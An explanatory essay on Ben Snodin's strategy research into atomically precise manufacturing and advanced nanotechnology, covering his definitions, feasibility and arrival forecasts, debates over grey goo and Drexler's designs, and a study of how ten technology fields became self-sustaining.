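# Ben Snodin's research on nanotechnology strategy and its lessons for governing new technologies

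## Snodin's research and the technology it concerns

Between 2020 and 2022, the researcher Ben Snodin studied whether and how people should prepare for machinery that builds products molecule by molecule. Nobody has built such machinery. Snodin's work is strategy research, which means research into what to do about a technology and when, rather than how to build it. He wrote for effective altruists, a movement of people who try to find the most useful things to do with their money and careers, and mainly for the longtermists among them, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry a good deal about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

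Snodin has an Oxford doctorate in DNA nanotechnology, which involves making very small structures out of strands of DNA, and spent five years as a quantitative analyst in finance. He then became a Senior Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. In early 2022 he moved to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. He now publishes as Benedict Bruckamp and works on testing AI models.

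In *Investigating how technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining* (September 2021), Snodin and Megan Kinniment compared the histories of ten research fields to see how such fields outgrow their dependence on a few people or funders. Snodin's main statement on nanotechnology is *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2022 ("EA" is effective altruism, and a cause area is a problem that its members might take up). He had thought about the topic on and off for about 20 months, or roughly nine months of full-time work by his estimate, and he warned that some of his definitions were tentative. In November 2022 he announced a reading list in *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*, with over 40 articles that he and his colleague Marie Davidsen Buhl had sorted by their relevance to newcomers.

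### Drexler's idea and today's nanotechnology

The technology goes back to Eric Drexler, who described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). In Drexler's picture, tiny machines take in small molecules, move each one to a chosen place and bond it there. Successively larger machines then assemble the resulting parts until the product is the size of a laptop or bigger. Drexler and Dennis Pamlin call the basic device a productive nanosystem in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (2013). It works under programmable control, and every defect-free copy of its product has the same arrangement of atoms. The vision was first called molecular nanotechnology and later atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

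Drexler's idea concerns a method of production, but most people now use "nanotechnology" to mean a loose set of research areas that deal with physical systems between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and an atom is often 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres wide.) Many other fields work at that scale without using the name, so the size range does not define the subject very well.

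An illustration in Drexler and Pamlin's report shows an atomically precise biomolecular structure of about half a million atoms. Chemists can make it quickly and cheaply by self-assembly, in which the component molecules drift about and settle into place because of how they attract one another. Much of DNA nanotechnology, the field of Snodin's doctorate, works this way. The structure is as precise as Drexler wants, but the process differs from the manufacturing he envisions because no machine puts the molecules in place.

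Opinions differ widely on how close Drexler's version is. Pamlin wrote in the report's preface that a nanotechnology revolution was no longer in doubt, though its speed and size were. A short 2015 investigation by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also published as GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, found little consensus on whether, how or when anyone could build APM. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) still placed development at an early stage and complained that older, speculative papers often dominate the literature.

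### Core, complex and consequential APM

Some of that disagreement comes from the term, which can cover anything from a single working molecular machine to a factory that makes nearly everything. Snodin found that people usually used it vaguely, and he split the idea into three separate concepts.

Core APM is a system of nanoscale machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful products, where both the machines and the products have exactly the intended atomic structure. They do this by using short-range forces to steer each molecule so that it forms a stable bond with a half-finished product. The ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, fits this description. It joins amino acids into a chain, and both the ribosome and the resulting protein are atomically precise. Core APM is therefore possible, since living cells depend on it.

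Complex APM adds most of the factory-like features of Drexler's vision. The machinery is extremely intricate, consists of very stiff parts, runs in a vacuum and performs many operations per second. It feeds a series of progressively larger assembly systems, so that products can range from the nanoscale to a metre and beyond. Snodin slightly relaxes the core conditions here, requiring only that the machines and products be mostly atomically precise and the assembly mostly mechanical. A system could therefore qualify as complex APM without strictly meeting the definition of core APM, though this matters little.

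Consequential APM is complex APM that performs well enough to matter to the world. It can make a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery can make a kilogram of product in three days or less.

Nature offers no example of complex or consequential APM. A ribosome is a soft molecule that works in the watery interior of a cell and makes only proteins. It proves that molecular machines can build exact molecules, but not that stiff machines in a vacuum could build laptops. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours took a similar view in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* in August 2022, expressing confidence that simple APM is possible but doubt about anything advanced enough to deliver the larger benefits people hope for.

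Snodin distinguished complex APM from consequential APM because he could imagine one without the other. A molecular factory might work but break down too often, or cost too much to maintain, to produce anything cheaply. Anyone sure that complex APM would soon lead to consequential APM could drop the distinction, and Snodin suspected this was partly why people so often treat the two as one.

Snodin's definition is less demanding than Drexler's. Citing Drexler's books, Snodin gives Drexler's figures as $1 per kilogram or less, with machinery that produces its own weight every three hours or less. Snodin's cost limit is 1,000 times higher, and his time limit of three days allows machinery to be 24 times slower. He chose the looser limits deliberately. He thought they were still more than enough to imply an extremely important technology, and they might cover more of the ways the next few decades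 could go.

A price of $1,000 per kilogram might not change much, however. A commenter under the post worked out the figures for solar panels. A typical cell is 0.4 millimetres thick, so a square metre weighs a little under a kilogram and would cost a little under $1,000. At 20% efficiency in full sun, it yields 200 watts. That comes to about $5 per watt, significantly more than solar cells already cost, although cells with thinner active layers would do better. Batteries already sold for less than $1,000 per kilogram. For goods like these, the price limit achieves little by itself, so the requirement of "very high performance" matters more, and Snodin did not quantify it.

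### Why Snodin widened the subject

As far as Snodin knew, effective altruists who had looked at this area had looked only at APM. He valued APM as an unusually concrete vision of a future technology, but he worried that it was too narrow a focus. A future technology might match APM's output but work quite differently. Most of its machinery might not be atomically precise, or might not be stiff. It might rely heavily on some physical process other than mechanical positioning, and important components might be larger than the nanoscale.

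He therefore proposed a broader category, advanced nanotechnology: any highly advanced technology that uses nanoscale machinery to finely image and control processes at the nanoscale, and whose manufacturing power roughly matches or exceeds that of consequential APM. (The summary at the top of his post still includes mechanical assembly in the definition. The full version leaves it out, as it has to if the category is to do its job.)

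The change makes sense for strategy, because a government worried about who can manufacture a weapon has little reason to care whether the machine that made it was stiff. Snodin also guessed that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there would be a roughly 80% chance that it did not look like complex APM. A forecast for APM alone could therefore be much too low as a forecast for advanced nanotechnology.

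However, the wider definition covers anything about as powerful as APM, so it doesn't come with designs that a physicist can examine and criticise, as APM does. Snodin also had to explain APM before he could say what he meant by advanced nanotechnology.

### What the technology might do

Snodin singled out four effects as among the most important for the long-term future. He described the first two using categories from philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about technologies that could bring down civilisation by default.

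The first is that ordinary people might be able to make nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens or worse if small, cheap devices could make almost anything. Snodin found this plausible, assuming society failed to regulate and control the technology.

Even if ordinary people were denied access to advanced nanotechnology, states might use it to build weapons more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than today's nuclear and biological arsenals. Snodin thought it very plausible that some states would see enough strategic benefit to want such weapons, even though they could kill everyone, including the states' own citizens. He cited an interview in which the researcher Carl Shulman said that the Soviet biological weapons programme had worked on making smallpox deadlier and on defeating vaccines, whereas the United States had turned away from weapons it could not aim. Snodin added that a weapon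 able to kill everybody would presumably appeal less than one that would kill a fraction of the world's population.

The third effect would reduce the risk to humanity. States might replace their most dangerous weapons with less dangerous ones that are more useful in war. Snodin rated this as very plausible too.

The last effect is that advanced nanotechnology could make computers cheaper and more powerful, which could bring forward transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Snodin very tentatively expected this effect to appear before the other three. He also speculated that abundant computing power might change what kind of AI people build by favouring the training methods already in use, which could affect safety.

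Snodin guessed that if advanced nanotechnology arrived within 20 years and before TAI, there was something like a 70% chance of very dramatic effects, at least about as important as these four. The guess doesn't cover whether the technology will arrive or is even possible (he put the chance that it is possible at 20–70%), and a dramatic effect may be a good one. The basis for the guess is slight, as he admitted in a footnote. He found it hard to imagine the technology not being a very big deal, but he had not thought about the question at length and allowed that his imagination might not be very good.

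Snodin had no settled view on whether the technology's effects would be good or bad overall, and he did not know whether he would rather learn that it was coming sooner than expected or later. One difficulty is that the same capability could do both good and harm. In an appendix, he imagined states that cheaply manufacture insect-sized drones to watch and control the whole population without killing anyone. Such a system might permanently fix one set of values in place, which he thought would probably be very bad, but it might also stop the lone bomb-maker of his first scenario.

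In its profile, 80,000 Hours gives a similar list and is equally unsure about the balance. It adds that cheap and rapid manufacture could speed up the design and testing of weapons, and that better medicine could help people withstand pandemics. But it takes its definition of advanced nanotechnology from Snodin and relies on his estimates, so its agreement adds little independent support.

### Grey goo

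The best-known fear about nanotechnology is "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines escape control and turn the world into copies of themselves. Drexler raised it in 1986, imagining artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, that crowd out real ones and fill the biosphere with foliage nothing can eat (quoted in Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). Snodin listed grey goo among the weapons states might build.

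A commenter under Snodin's post doubted that a self-replicating nanoscale machine was likely to convert the planet into copies of itself. Living organisms are such machines, and none of the millions of kinds seems to have come close to doing this. One could object that if any had, nobody would be here to notice. The commenter answered that we see no near-catastrophes either, and those would have left observers.

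There are also ecological reasons to think this record is more than luck. An organism that does well in one niche tends to do worse in others. When a population explodes, its predators multiply. Organisms that eat other organisms run out of food if they breed too fast, and those that live on sunlight cannot move quickly. The commenter conceded that engineered machines might escape some of these limits, since designers are not restricted to step-by-step local improvement as evolution is. But the same manufacturing power might let defenders spot a dangerous replicator early and build something specifically to destroy it.

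Grey goo looks even less useful as a weapon, because it would probably destroy whoever released it, which makes it hard to use as a credible threat. That changes if one side has secretly prepared a defence that works only for itself, but then the danger to humanity as a whole may be smaller. A replicator that spreads only inside human bodies seems much easier to make, but it would be a bioweapon, which Snodin's list already covers.

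Drexler had by then played down the fear himself. In June 2004 an Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), publicised a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that non-replicating systems are simpler and more efficient. If so, a manufacturer has no reason to build a runaway replicator, and the remaining worry is that someone might build one on purpose. GiveWell likewise judged that such machines would require deliberate design and might not be possible. Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a paper on how far replicators could consume the living world, thought them hard to build.

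None of this rules out grey goo. Another commenter, who had worked with a related startup 20 years earlier, wanted more research on it and thought that little had happened since Freitas's paper. But Snodin's case does not depend on grey goo. He thought it was the only effect on his main list that required novel nanoscale devices as products, though the components of new weapons and computers might arguably count too. The other effects need only an extremely powerful and flexible factory.

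## Engineering arguments and forecasts of arrival

The argument that molecular machinery could make goods cheaply by the kilogram starts from the machinery's small size. Small, stiff parts that move only short distances can repeat their motions very often, and many of them fit in a small space. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin imagined a system of machines that fills a cube 1,000 nanometres on a side and performs one assembly operation at a time. A trillion such systems would fit in a cubic centimetre. Today's microscopes that move single atoms each take up about a cubic centimetre or more and also work on one atom at a time.

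A cube of diamond that size contains about 176 billion atoms. Snodin's limit for consequential APM is that a system makes its own mass within three days. A system as dense as diamond that added one carbon atom per operation would need roughly 700,000 operations a second to meet that limit. Among the capabilities Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems*, Open Philanthropy lists more than a million operations a second, with reactive molecules positioned to within about 0.1 nanometres. So even Snodin's relaxed limit would require speeds close to Drexler's, unless each operation added more than one atom or the designers fit more tools into the same space.

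Manufacturing is supposed to be cheap because the machinery can copy itself. If it can make almost anything, it can make more of itself, so the first factory can build the rest. It might also refine its own raw materials and process its own waste. Carbon is a convenient main ingredient because it is fairly abundant and, as diamond, very strong.

Snodin also appealed to biology. Some bacteria double in number in under ten minutes, and according to Freitas and Merkle's figures in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a ribosome can make its own mass of protein in about 5 to 12 minutes. Three days is more than 400 times as long as ten minutes. The comparison is limited, though, because neither bacteria nor ribosomes are stiff machines working in a vacuum.

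### Snodin's guesses about feasibility

Snodin thought there was a 50% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build complex APM, regardless of the economics. Complex APM needs no new physics, Drexler's sketch looked reasonable to him, and nobody had shown that it couldn't work. But atoms come in a limited range of types and sizes, and there may be no arrangement of them that makes the required parts.

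Snodin gave consequential APM a 10–50% chance of being possible if complex APM is possible. Multiplying by his 50% for complex APM gives 5–25%. Consequential APM might not be possible because of breakdowns and upkeep, or because no design can exploit the theoretical advantages of small size. He guessed 20–70% for advanced nanotechnology, about three times his figure for consequential APM, because the category covers so many other designs. By his own account, he based these estimates on fairly shallow thinking, and they were unstable.

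A commenter under the post thought the lack of a refutation should carry very little weight, because scientists who conclude that Drexler's designs won't work have no reason to publish. The commenter said the question is marginal to their own research and does nothing for their careers. Snodin agreed about the incentives but still counted the lack of great rebuttals as some evidence.

### Friction, heat and noise

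The same commenter listed technical doubts about *Nanosystems*, and expanded the list in January 2023. The first was that some of the best nanoscale bearings available, made from nested carbon nanotubes, seemed to have friction orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's figures. That would matter a great deal because friction produces heat, and the commenter considered heat and cooling generally weak points in the book.

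The friction estimates are uncertain, though. Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2012) noted that published figures for nanotube bearings differed by as much as eight orders of magnitude. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler did consider friction, analysing low-friction bearings in 1987 and again in *Nanosystems*. The dispute is over whether his estimates hold for real surfaces and edges.

Another doubt was about the machine as a whole, because *Nanosystems* mostly analyses separate parts and the places where they meet. Holding an arm's tip steady is not much use if the object it is building wobbles relative to the arm. The physicist Richard Jones had made a similar point in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Drexler had calculated that heat could shake the tip of a positioning arm by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepted this as a necessary condition but not obviously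 a sufficient one, and wanted simulations of fairly complex machines in which the mounting shakes as well.

Such simulations are hard. According to the commenter, methods that calculate from basic physics were accurate only to within a few per cent even on easy properties, and simulations of motion were hard to run for longer than picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A machine that performs a million operations a second takes a million picoseconds for each. So an engineer cannot simply design the factory on a computer and trust the result.

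In the comments on *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, a post about why Drexler's early prediction failed, someone with a doctorate in scanning tunnelling microscopy complained that atoms stick, clump unpredictably and react with stray gas even in an excellent vacuum. A molecular ratchet meant to dispense one atom at a time will sometimes run backwards. Another commenter replied that the designer can drive the ratchet with 20 times the typical thermal energy, which makes a reversal extremely unlikely. That does seem to solve the ratchet problem, though it produces more heat. It helps less with stray gas, which can nudge an atom slightly out of place and cause a bad bond later.

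None of these points proves that APM is impossible, and the first commenter didn't claim that they did. The commenter would not have been surprised if machines could beat biology by a couple of orders of magnitude at making the sorts of things biology makes, but a factory for almost everything seemed much harder. Snodin reads Jones as holding a similar view, that something like complex APM may be feasible, but probably not with the powers that consequential APM requires.

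### The hard path and the soft path

There are two main proposed routes to advanced nanotechnology. On the "hard path", researchers use scanning probe microscopes, which bring a probe close enough to a surface to detect and move individual atoms. On the "soft path", they use proteins, DNA or similar synthetic molecules, mainly as building material outside living cells. The resulting structures might hold reactive molecules in chosen positions to build the next generation of machinery, which would be stiffer.

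Snodin guessed in 2022 that the world was spending $10–100 million a year on work fairly well directed at advanced nanotechnology. He thought most of it went to two hard-path efforts, at the companies Zyvex and Canadian Bank Note. He considered the soft path more promising, but admitted that he had mostly picked up this opinion from people around him, who may have got it from Drexler.

Neither path had progressed far. Techniques for moving atoms with microscopes did not seem to have improved much since IBM first did it in 1989. Nobody had yet used a protein structure to position molecules for assembly, although Snodin thought a grant-funded project might soon do it with DNA. He roughly guessed that 35 years of work had covered perhaps 10% of the distance to APM. At that pace the remaining 90% would take 315 years, so arriving sooner would require much faster progress.

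The hard path had already produced one clear disappointment, which a computational physicist describes in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started a collaboration to build a nanofactory out of diamond-like material, with commercial models planned for 2030. They simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and release it. Releasing the pair was difficult because it took less energy for the tool to pull it back up. In one set of simulations, the better version of the tool failed four times out of five, though a later paper claimed that it worked every time.

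The experiments didn't get far enough to settle this. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurry images of the surface, so the researchers could not have told whether they had placed an atom. They then moved to silicon, where they made a switch that they could flip by mechanical force. Moriarty said that, as of 2023, nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

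Hard-path work has since advanced. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) presented a different way of using the microscope. The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The company's initials suggest that it is the Canadian Bank Note project Snodin had in mind. A normal scanning tunneling microscope scans a sharp tip across a flat sample. In the inverted version, tall molecules stand on the sample and a large, flat silicon chip replaces the tip. Each molecule serves as both a probe for imaging the chip and a tool that reacts with it.

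*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes the procedure. The tool is a small diamond-like cage containing germanium, with a pair of carbon atoms attached and an iodine atom as a protective cap. It resembles the tool in the old simulations. The team works at four degrees above absolute zero. A change in the image of the chip confirms that the cap is off and the tool is ready. The team uses electrons to strip hydrogen from the chip where it wants a bond to form, then repeatedly brings the chip and tool together and apart until they react. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), CBN researchers add carbon atoms and remove silicon atoms at controlled positions on bare silicon, producing a range of previously unreported structures.

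These results overturn Snodin's premise that atomic manipulation had hardly improved since 1989. They also weaken his case for ranking the hard path second, which rested partly on the fact that years of work had produced little. He had said that surprisingly fast progress on this path was perhaps the most likely way for the technology to prove easier than it looked, so these results are the kind of sign he wanted people to watch for.

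They provide much less evidence about consequential APM. The team works on silicon, in extreme cold, with individual molecular tools. At one atom a second, a single tool would need more than 5,000 years to fill the 1,000-nanometre cube from the start of this section. Speed and cost separate a laboratory demonstration from a factory, and CBN's papers don't yet address either.

More has been built on the soft path. Jones, in *The slow road to digital matter*, says DNA nanotechnology has achieved a version of digitally specified structures and devices, within a narrow range of materials. Chemists in Britain have built a molecular arm, powered by changes in acidity, that picks up a cargo molecule on one side and sets it down on the other. Jones thinks these successes count against Drexler's approach. Inside a warm, wet cell, everything jiggles, surfaces stick and momentum barely matters, so evolution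 produced designs unlike anything in a machine shop. If he is right, a version of advanced nanotechnology could still arrive, but it probably wouldn't look like complex APM.

AI is also more obviously useful for protein engineering. Snodin cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a notable aid. The commenter who criticised *Nanosystems* expected machine learning to help little with Drexler's stiff machines, which nobody has built, because their structures are so unlike anything in the data. Both could be right, since they were discussing different technologies.

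### The forecast for 2040

Snodin's median date for the arrival of advanced nanotechnology was 2110, assuming it is possible. The median needs this assumption because he sometimes put the chance that it is possible below 50%, and in that case there is no date by which it is more likely than not to exist.

Snodin estimated a 4–5% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040, which he reached by adding two cases. He gave a 1–2% chance that it arrives by then without transformative AI (TAI) coming first. For the case where TAI comes first, he multiplied three guesses: a 16% chance of TAI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that someone then develops it between the arrival of TAI and 2040. The product is about 3%. He called the numbers "very made up and not stable".

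Other people's guesses differ widely. Daniel Eth, a former colleague of Snodin's who had spent time thinking about APM, gave a probability of 1% for roughly the case without TAI and didn't expect his estimate to change by more than a factor of ten. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away, or between 2113 and 2313. Snodin's median falls just before the start of that range. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written by a physicist, guesses at least 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, if it happens at all.

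A commenter who had been involved in a related start-up 20 years earlier was much more optimistic. Another commenter's reference suggests that he was Peter McCluskey. He thought Drexler's technology was probably achievable in under ten years, but only with about a billion dollars and an organisation at least as competent as the Apollo programme, and he saw no sign of either. He expected profits to be distant and thought whoever built the first assembler would probably lose the market to customers who used it to build better ones. *Drexler's nanotech forecast* makes much the same argument and suggests perhaps 10 to 20 years on a typical budget. His estimate doesn't really conflict with a low forecast for 2040, because it depends on a project that nobody has started.

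One reason to discount the optimists is that three earlier forecasts were too early. According to that post, Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist within 30 years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that they would come by 2010, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025.

The critic of *Nanosystems* put the chance of the technology arriving by 2040 below 1 in 10,000, at least 100 times lower than Snodin's figure for the case without TAI. They argued that no current research programme would get there in time, and that even a megaproject would have little chance of solving so many problems within three generations of graduate students. Snodin wasn't sure he disagreed with any of that, but he replied partly that being 99.99% sure requires ruling out having made a serious mistake without noticing. The critic objected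 that this reasoning can end up giving every far-fetched scenario about the same probability, however many separate things have to go right. I think that objection is fair, but it supports a figure below 1% more easily than one below 0.01%.

The more important part of the reply is that Snodin's main scenario without TAI still involves very powerful AI, just short of transformative, that greatly speeds up the relevant science. His 1–2% estimate is therefore also largely a forecast about AI, and much of the commenter's disagreement with him comes from doubts about machine learning.

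### What faster AI does to the numbers

If Snodin's 16% chance of TAI is raised, the other terms should change too. If TAI comes sooner, more years remain before 2040 to develop nanotechnology, so the 40% should rise. The case without TAI would cover fewer possible futures, so the 1–2% should fall, though AI just short of TAI would offset some of that fall.

The table uses Snodin's 50% for feasibility throughout and varies the other assumptions. For illustration only, his 40% is taken as the chance of success within five years of work after TAI, with the same chance each year, so ten years would give 64%. The last row treats Kurzweil's date of 2029 for superhuman AI as certain, and superhuman AI as equivalent to TAI. Jones reports that many in Silicon Valley think Kurzweil's wider timetable is well on schedule.

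| Assumption | TAI by 2040 | Developed after TAI, if possible | With TAI first | Without TAI first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snodin in 2022 | 16% | 40% | 3% | 1–2% | 4–5% |
| Even odds of TAI by 2040 | 50% | 40% | 10% | about 1% | about 11% |
| Even odds, and ten years to work | 50% | 64% | 16% | about 1% | about 17% |
| Kurzweil's 2029 | 100% | about 67% | about 34% | near zero | about 34% |

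The total probability can't exceed the chance that the technology is possible, and it depends more on that chance the sooner TAI arrives. With Kurzweil's date for TAI, raising the chance of feasibility from 20% to 70%, the two ends of Snodin's range, raises the total from about 14% to about 47%.

The figure for development after TAI is just as uncertain. One commenter under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* gave, as a wild guess, a 50% chance that a million superintelligent AIs could produce an extremely powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. Snodin's equivalent figure, the probability of feasibility multiplied by the probability of development, is 20%. The post expected experiments to cause delays, because someone has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed, and an automated laboratory would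 itself take years to build. The commenter thought a year or two might be enough, given AI systems that capable and plenty of people to carry out their instructions. Jones argues that if progress has been slow because Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology, it isn't clear that AI will help.

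## What the histories of ten research fields show

How soon anyone builds advanced nanotechnology depends partly on how many people try, and so far few have. In their 2021 study, Snodin and Kinniment asked how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, meaning they can attract money and people without relying on a particular small group of researchers or funders. The question seemed especially relevant to very ambitious technologies, because companies are unlikely to invest in them until academics have done a lot of the work.

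Kinniment began by reviewing the literature. Most of the relevant research uses citation data to predict which topics will grow quickly over the next few years, and these predictions seem to do better than chance. But the methods need published papers, so they are little use for a field that has hardly any. Snodin and Kinniment found no study that used real-world factors instead of citations to examine when large technology fields become self-sustaining, so they collected their own data.

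### Ten fields and 29 factors

The ten fields were AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits (control circuits made from genes), clean meat (meat grown from cells in a laboratory), DNA nanotechnology, APM, and an anti-ageing research programme called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). The researchers also studied reusable spaceflight but dropped it because, according to *Overview*, the project's guide to its data, most of the development happened outside universities.

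Snodin and Kinniment judged, for example, that quantum computing was not self-sustaining in 1993 but was by 1996. In 1993 a few theorists were working on it, apparently with money meant for basic physics, and the field could easily have faded. The next year Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used codes. By 1996 the US government was organising workshops and calling for research proposals, and experimenters had built a first quantum logic gate.

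For each field and each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether each of 29 conditions held. (The AI data stop in 1974, around the field's first slump.) "Early prototypes exist" means that someone has built a physical device to make progress towards the technology, and that it does at least part of what the full technology would do. An early fusion reactor counts even if it produces far too little fusion to generate power. "Risk tolerant funding" means more than about $2 million a year in 2021 money from funders who accept that the work may well fail. "No scientific pushback" means that people in the field noted neither prestigious critics nor general opposition from established scientists. A field's factor count is the number of conditions that hold in a given year.

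Snodin and Kinniment relied mostly on Wikipedia, web searches and skimmed papers or books. They spent roughly 10–20 hours on each field, or 5–6 on each of the two they already knew well. When they found no evidence for a condition, they often recorded a "no", so a well-documented field like fusion probably scores higher than an obscure one. The same person judged both a field's conditions and the year it became self-sustaining. Snodin did this for APM and DNA nanotechnology, and Kinniment did it for the rest. The dates and main reasons in the table come from their *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*.

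| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop, where many of the researchers first met |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | The first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers on human-designed circuits in one issue of *Nature* |
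| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several active groups, and new government nanotechnology programmes |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | A way to avoid the extreme inflammation that injected RNA caused |
| Clean meat | 2013 | A public tasting of a prototype burger |
| APM | Never | |
| SENS | Never | |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. Kinniment was unsure about fusion and chose 1955 partly because it fell about halfway between a false report of success in 1951 and declassification in 1958. Fields may also stop being self-sustaining. Snodin acknowledged that AI might have done so at some point between 1960 and 2000.

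### What happened before the fields took off

Snodin suggested that, judging by factor count alone, a field with fewer than 13 factors is unlikely to become self-sustaining in the next year, while one with more than 20 is potentially quite likely to. He would trust a high count much less if the field had been stuck there for a long time. The estimates are very uncertain because the data include only eight cases of a field becoming self-sustaining. Any self-sustaining field also has three of the 29 factors more or less by definition: funding, researchers, and contact among at least a handful of those researchers.

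The dating is a more serious problem. Snodin worried that whoever dated a field might favour, perhaps unconsciously, a year in which several conditions became true. That would make the factor count look better at predicting the dates than it is. *Overview* supports this concern, since it describes the dates as the most subjective part of the process and says the factor data often helped in choosing them.

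Snodin tested this by checking how well the factor count in one year matched a take-off up to 30 years earlier or later. The match was suspiciously good in the take-off year itself. That could be bias, or it could be a real effect, since events like Shor's discovery do change a field's prospects suddenly. He also moved the dates at random, typically by about three years, and dropped three fields at a time. The relationship between factor count and take-off held in both checks. I take this to show that no single date or field produces the result, but a three-year shift would not reveal a date that was wrong by ten years.

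The eight successful fields took a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work on the technology. Genetic circuits were the fastest at 5 years and clean meat the slowest at 63, while the other six took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26. A commenter suspected that the count for clean meat started when someone first had the idea, while the count for genetic circuits started later. Snodin replied that both started with actual work, and that Willem van Eelen had begun trying to develop clean meat in the 1950s.

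The two failures had been going for 31 and 40 years. Leaving them out makes fields look quicker than they are, so Snodin also used a standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, that counts unfinished cases for as long as they have lasted. It gives a mean of 31 years. About 11 of those years come from the gap between year 26 and year 63, when clean meat took off, so one unusual field strongly affects the mean. Taken literally, the method also implies that every field succeeds by year 63, which Snodin did not believe.

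In the 20 years before a field took off, researchers usually produced practical designs and prototypes, formed networks and found funders willing to take risks. Often someone published a key paper. All eight fields got their first prototype between the start of work and take-off. In five of them, relevant advances in fabrication came roughly 10–25 years earlier.

Some fields took off without a prestigious advocate, without most people having heard of the technology, or without international competition, so none of these was necessary. They can still be useful. Richard Feynman's interest probably helped quantum computing, and a false report of controlled fusion made several countries think they were already behind in a race. Snodin suspected that public awareness and prestigious advocates were rarer partly because they are harder to get.

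Risk-tolerant funding was not enough by itself for a field to take off. All eight fields that took off had it beforehand, some for more than ten years. APM and SENS also had it for a decade or more, but never took off.

### Why molecular nanotechnology stayed small

Snodin thought that the two failures, APM and SENS, looked by eye fairly similar in 2020 to the eight successes at take-off. But unlike all eight successes, they had no prototype and faced pushback from mainstream science.

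These shared features are limited evidence about why fields fail, because they come from only two cases. Snodin and Kinniment found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then failed, since such fields leave little trace. They picked two that they knew through effective altruist, rationalist and futurist circles. People in those circles may be especially drawn to ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists dislike, so the shared features may reflect how the two fields were chosen more than why fields fail. The lack of prototypes may also just mean that the goal was a long way off.

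Independent histories show the order of events. *Will Small be Beautiful* (McCray, 2005) traces how Eric Drexler's idea reached Washington. Drexler outlined it in a scientific paper in 1981 and became famous with a popular book in 1986. By 1991 *Science* was calling him "the apostle of nanotechnology", and one critic was calling the whole thing "nanoreligion". In June 1992 he told a Senate hearing chaired by Al Gore that control over individual molecules could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient. Gore was enthusiastic, but many scientists were not, and some complained that visionaries were using up credibility that laboratory researchers had earned.

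Mihail Roco, an engineer at the US National Science Foundation, then set out to build a large research programme without the more exaggerated claims. He organised a workshop in 1997 and took a proposal for about $500 million to the White House in March 1999. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and Congress gave it about $465 million for the first year, 72% more than the government had spent on nanotechnology the year before. Its supporters argued that the United States was competing with Japan and Europe, and that the initiative would support individual scientists all over the country. They also borrowed from Drexler. Clinton's science adviser spoke of manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an image McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

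Drexler's fame helped raise money, but the money went to other people. Drexler complained that the initiative's leaders had dropped the original vision of nanoscale machines because public fear of its dangers might threaten their funding.

Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience*, argues that the scientists who adopted the word "nanotechnology" were never one group. Precision engineers, semiconductor physicists, colloid chemists and others already had their own fields, and they had a clear reason to adopt the label once governments attached money to nanotechnology. He therefore thinks it is too simple to say, as one popular account does, that ordinary scientists stole the word from the visionaries. Richard Jones took part in these debates and advised a funding agency, so he is not a neutral observer, but his point about the scientists is a good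 one. He also thinks it is a serious mistake to leave Drexler out of the history, as some popular accounts do.

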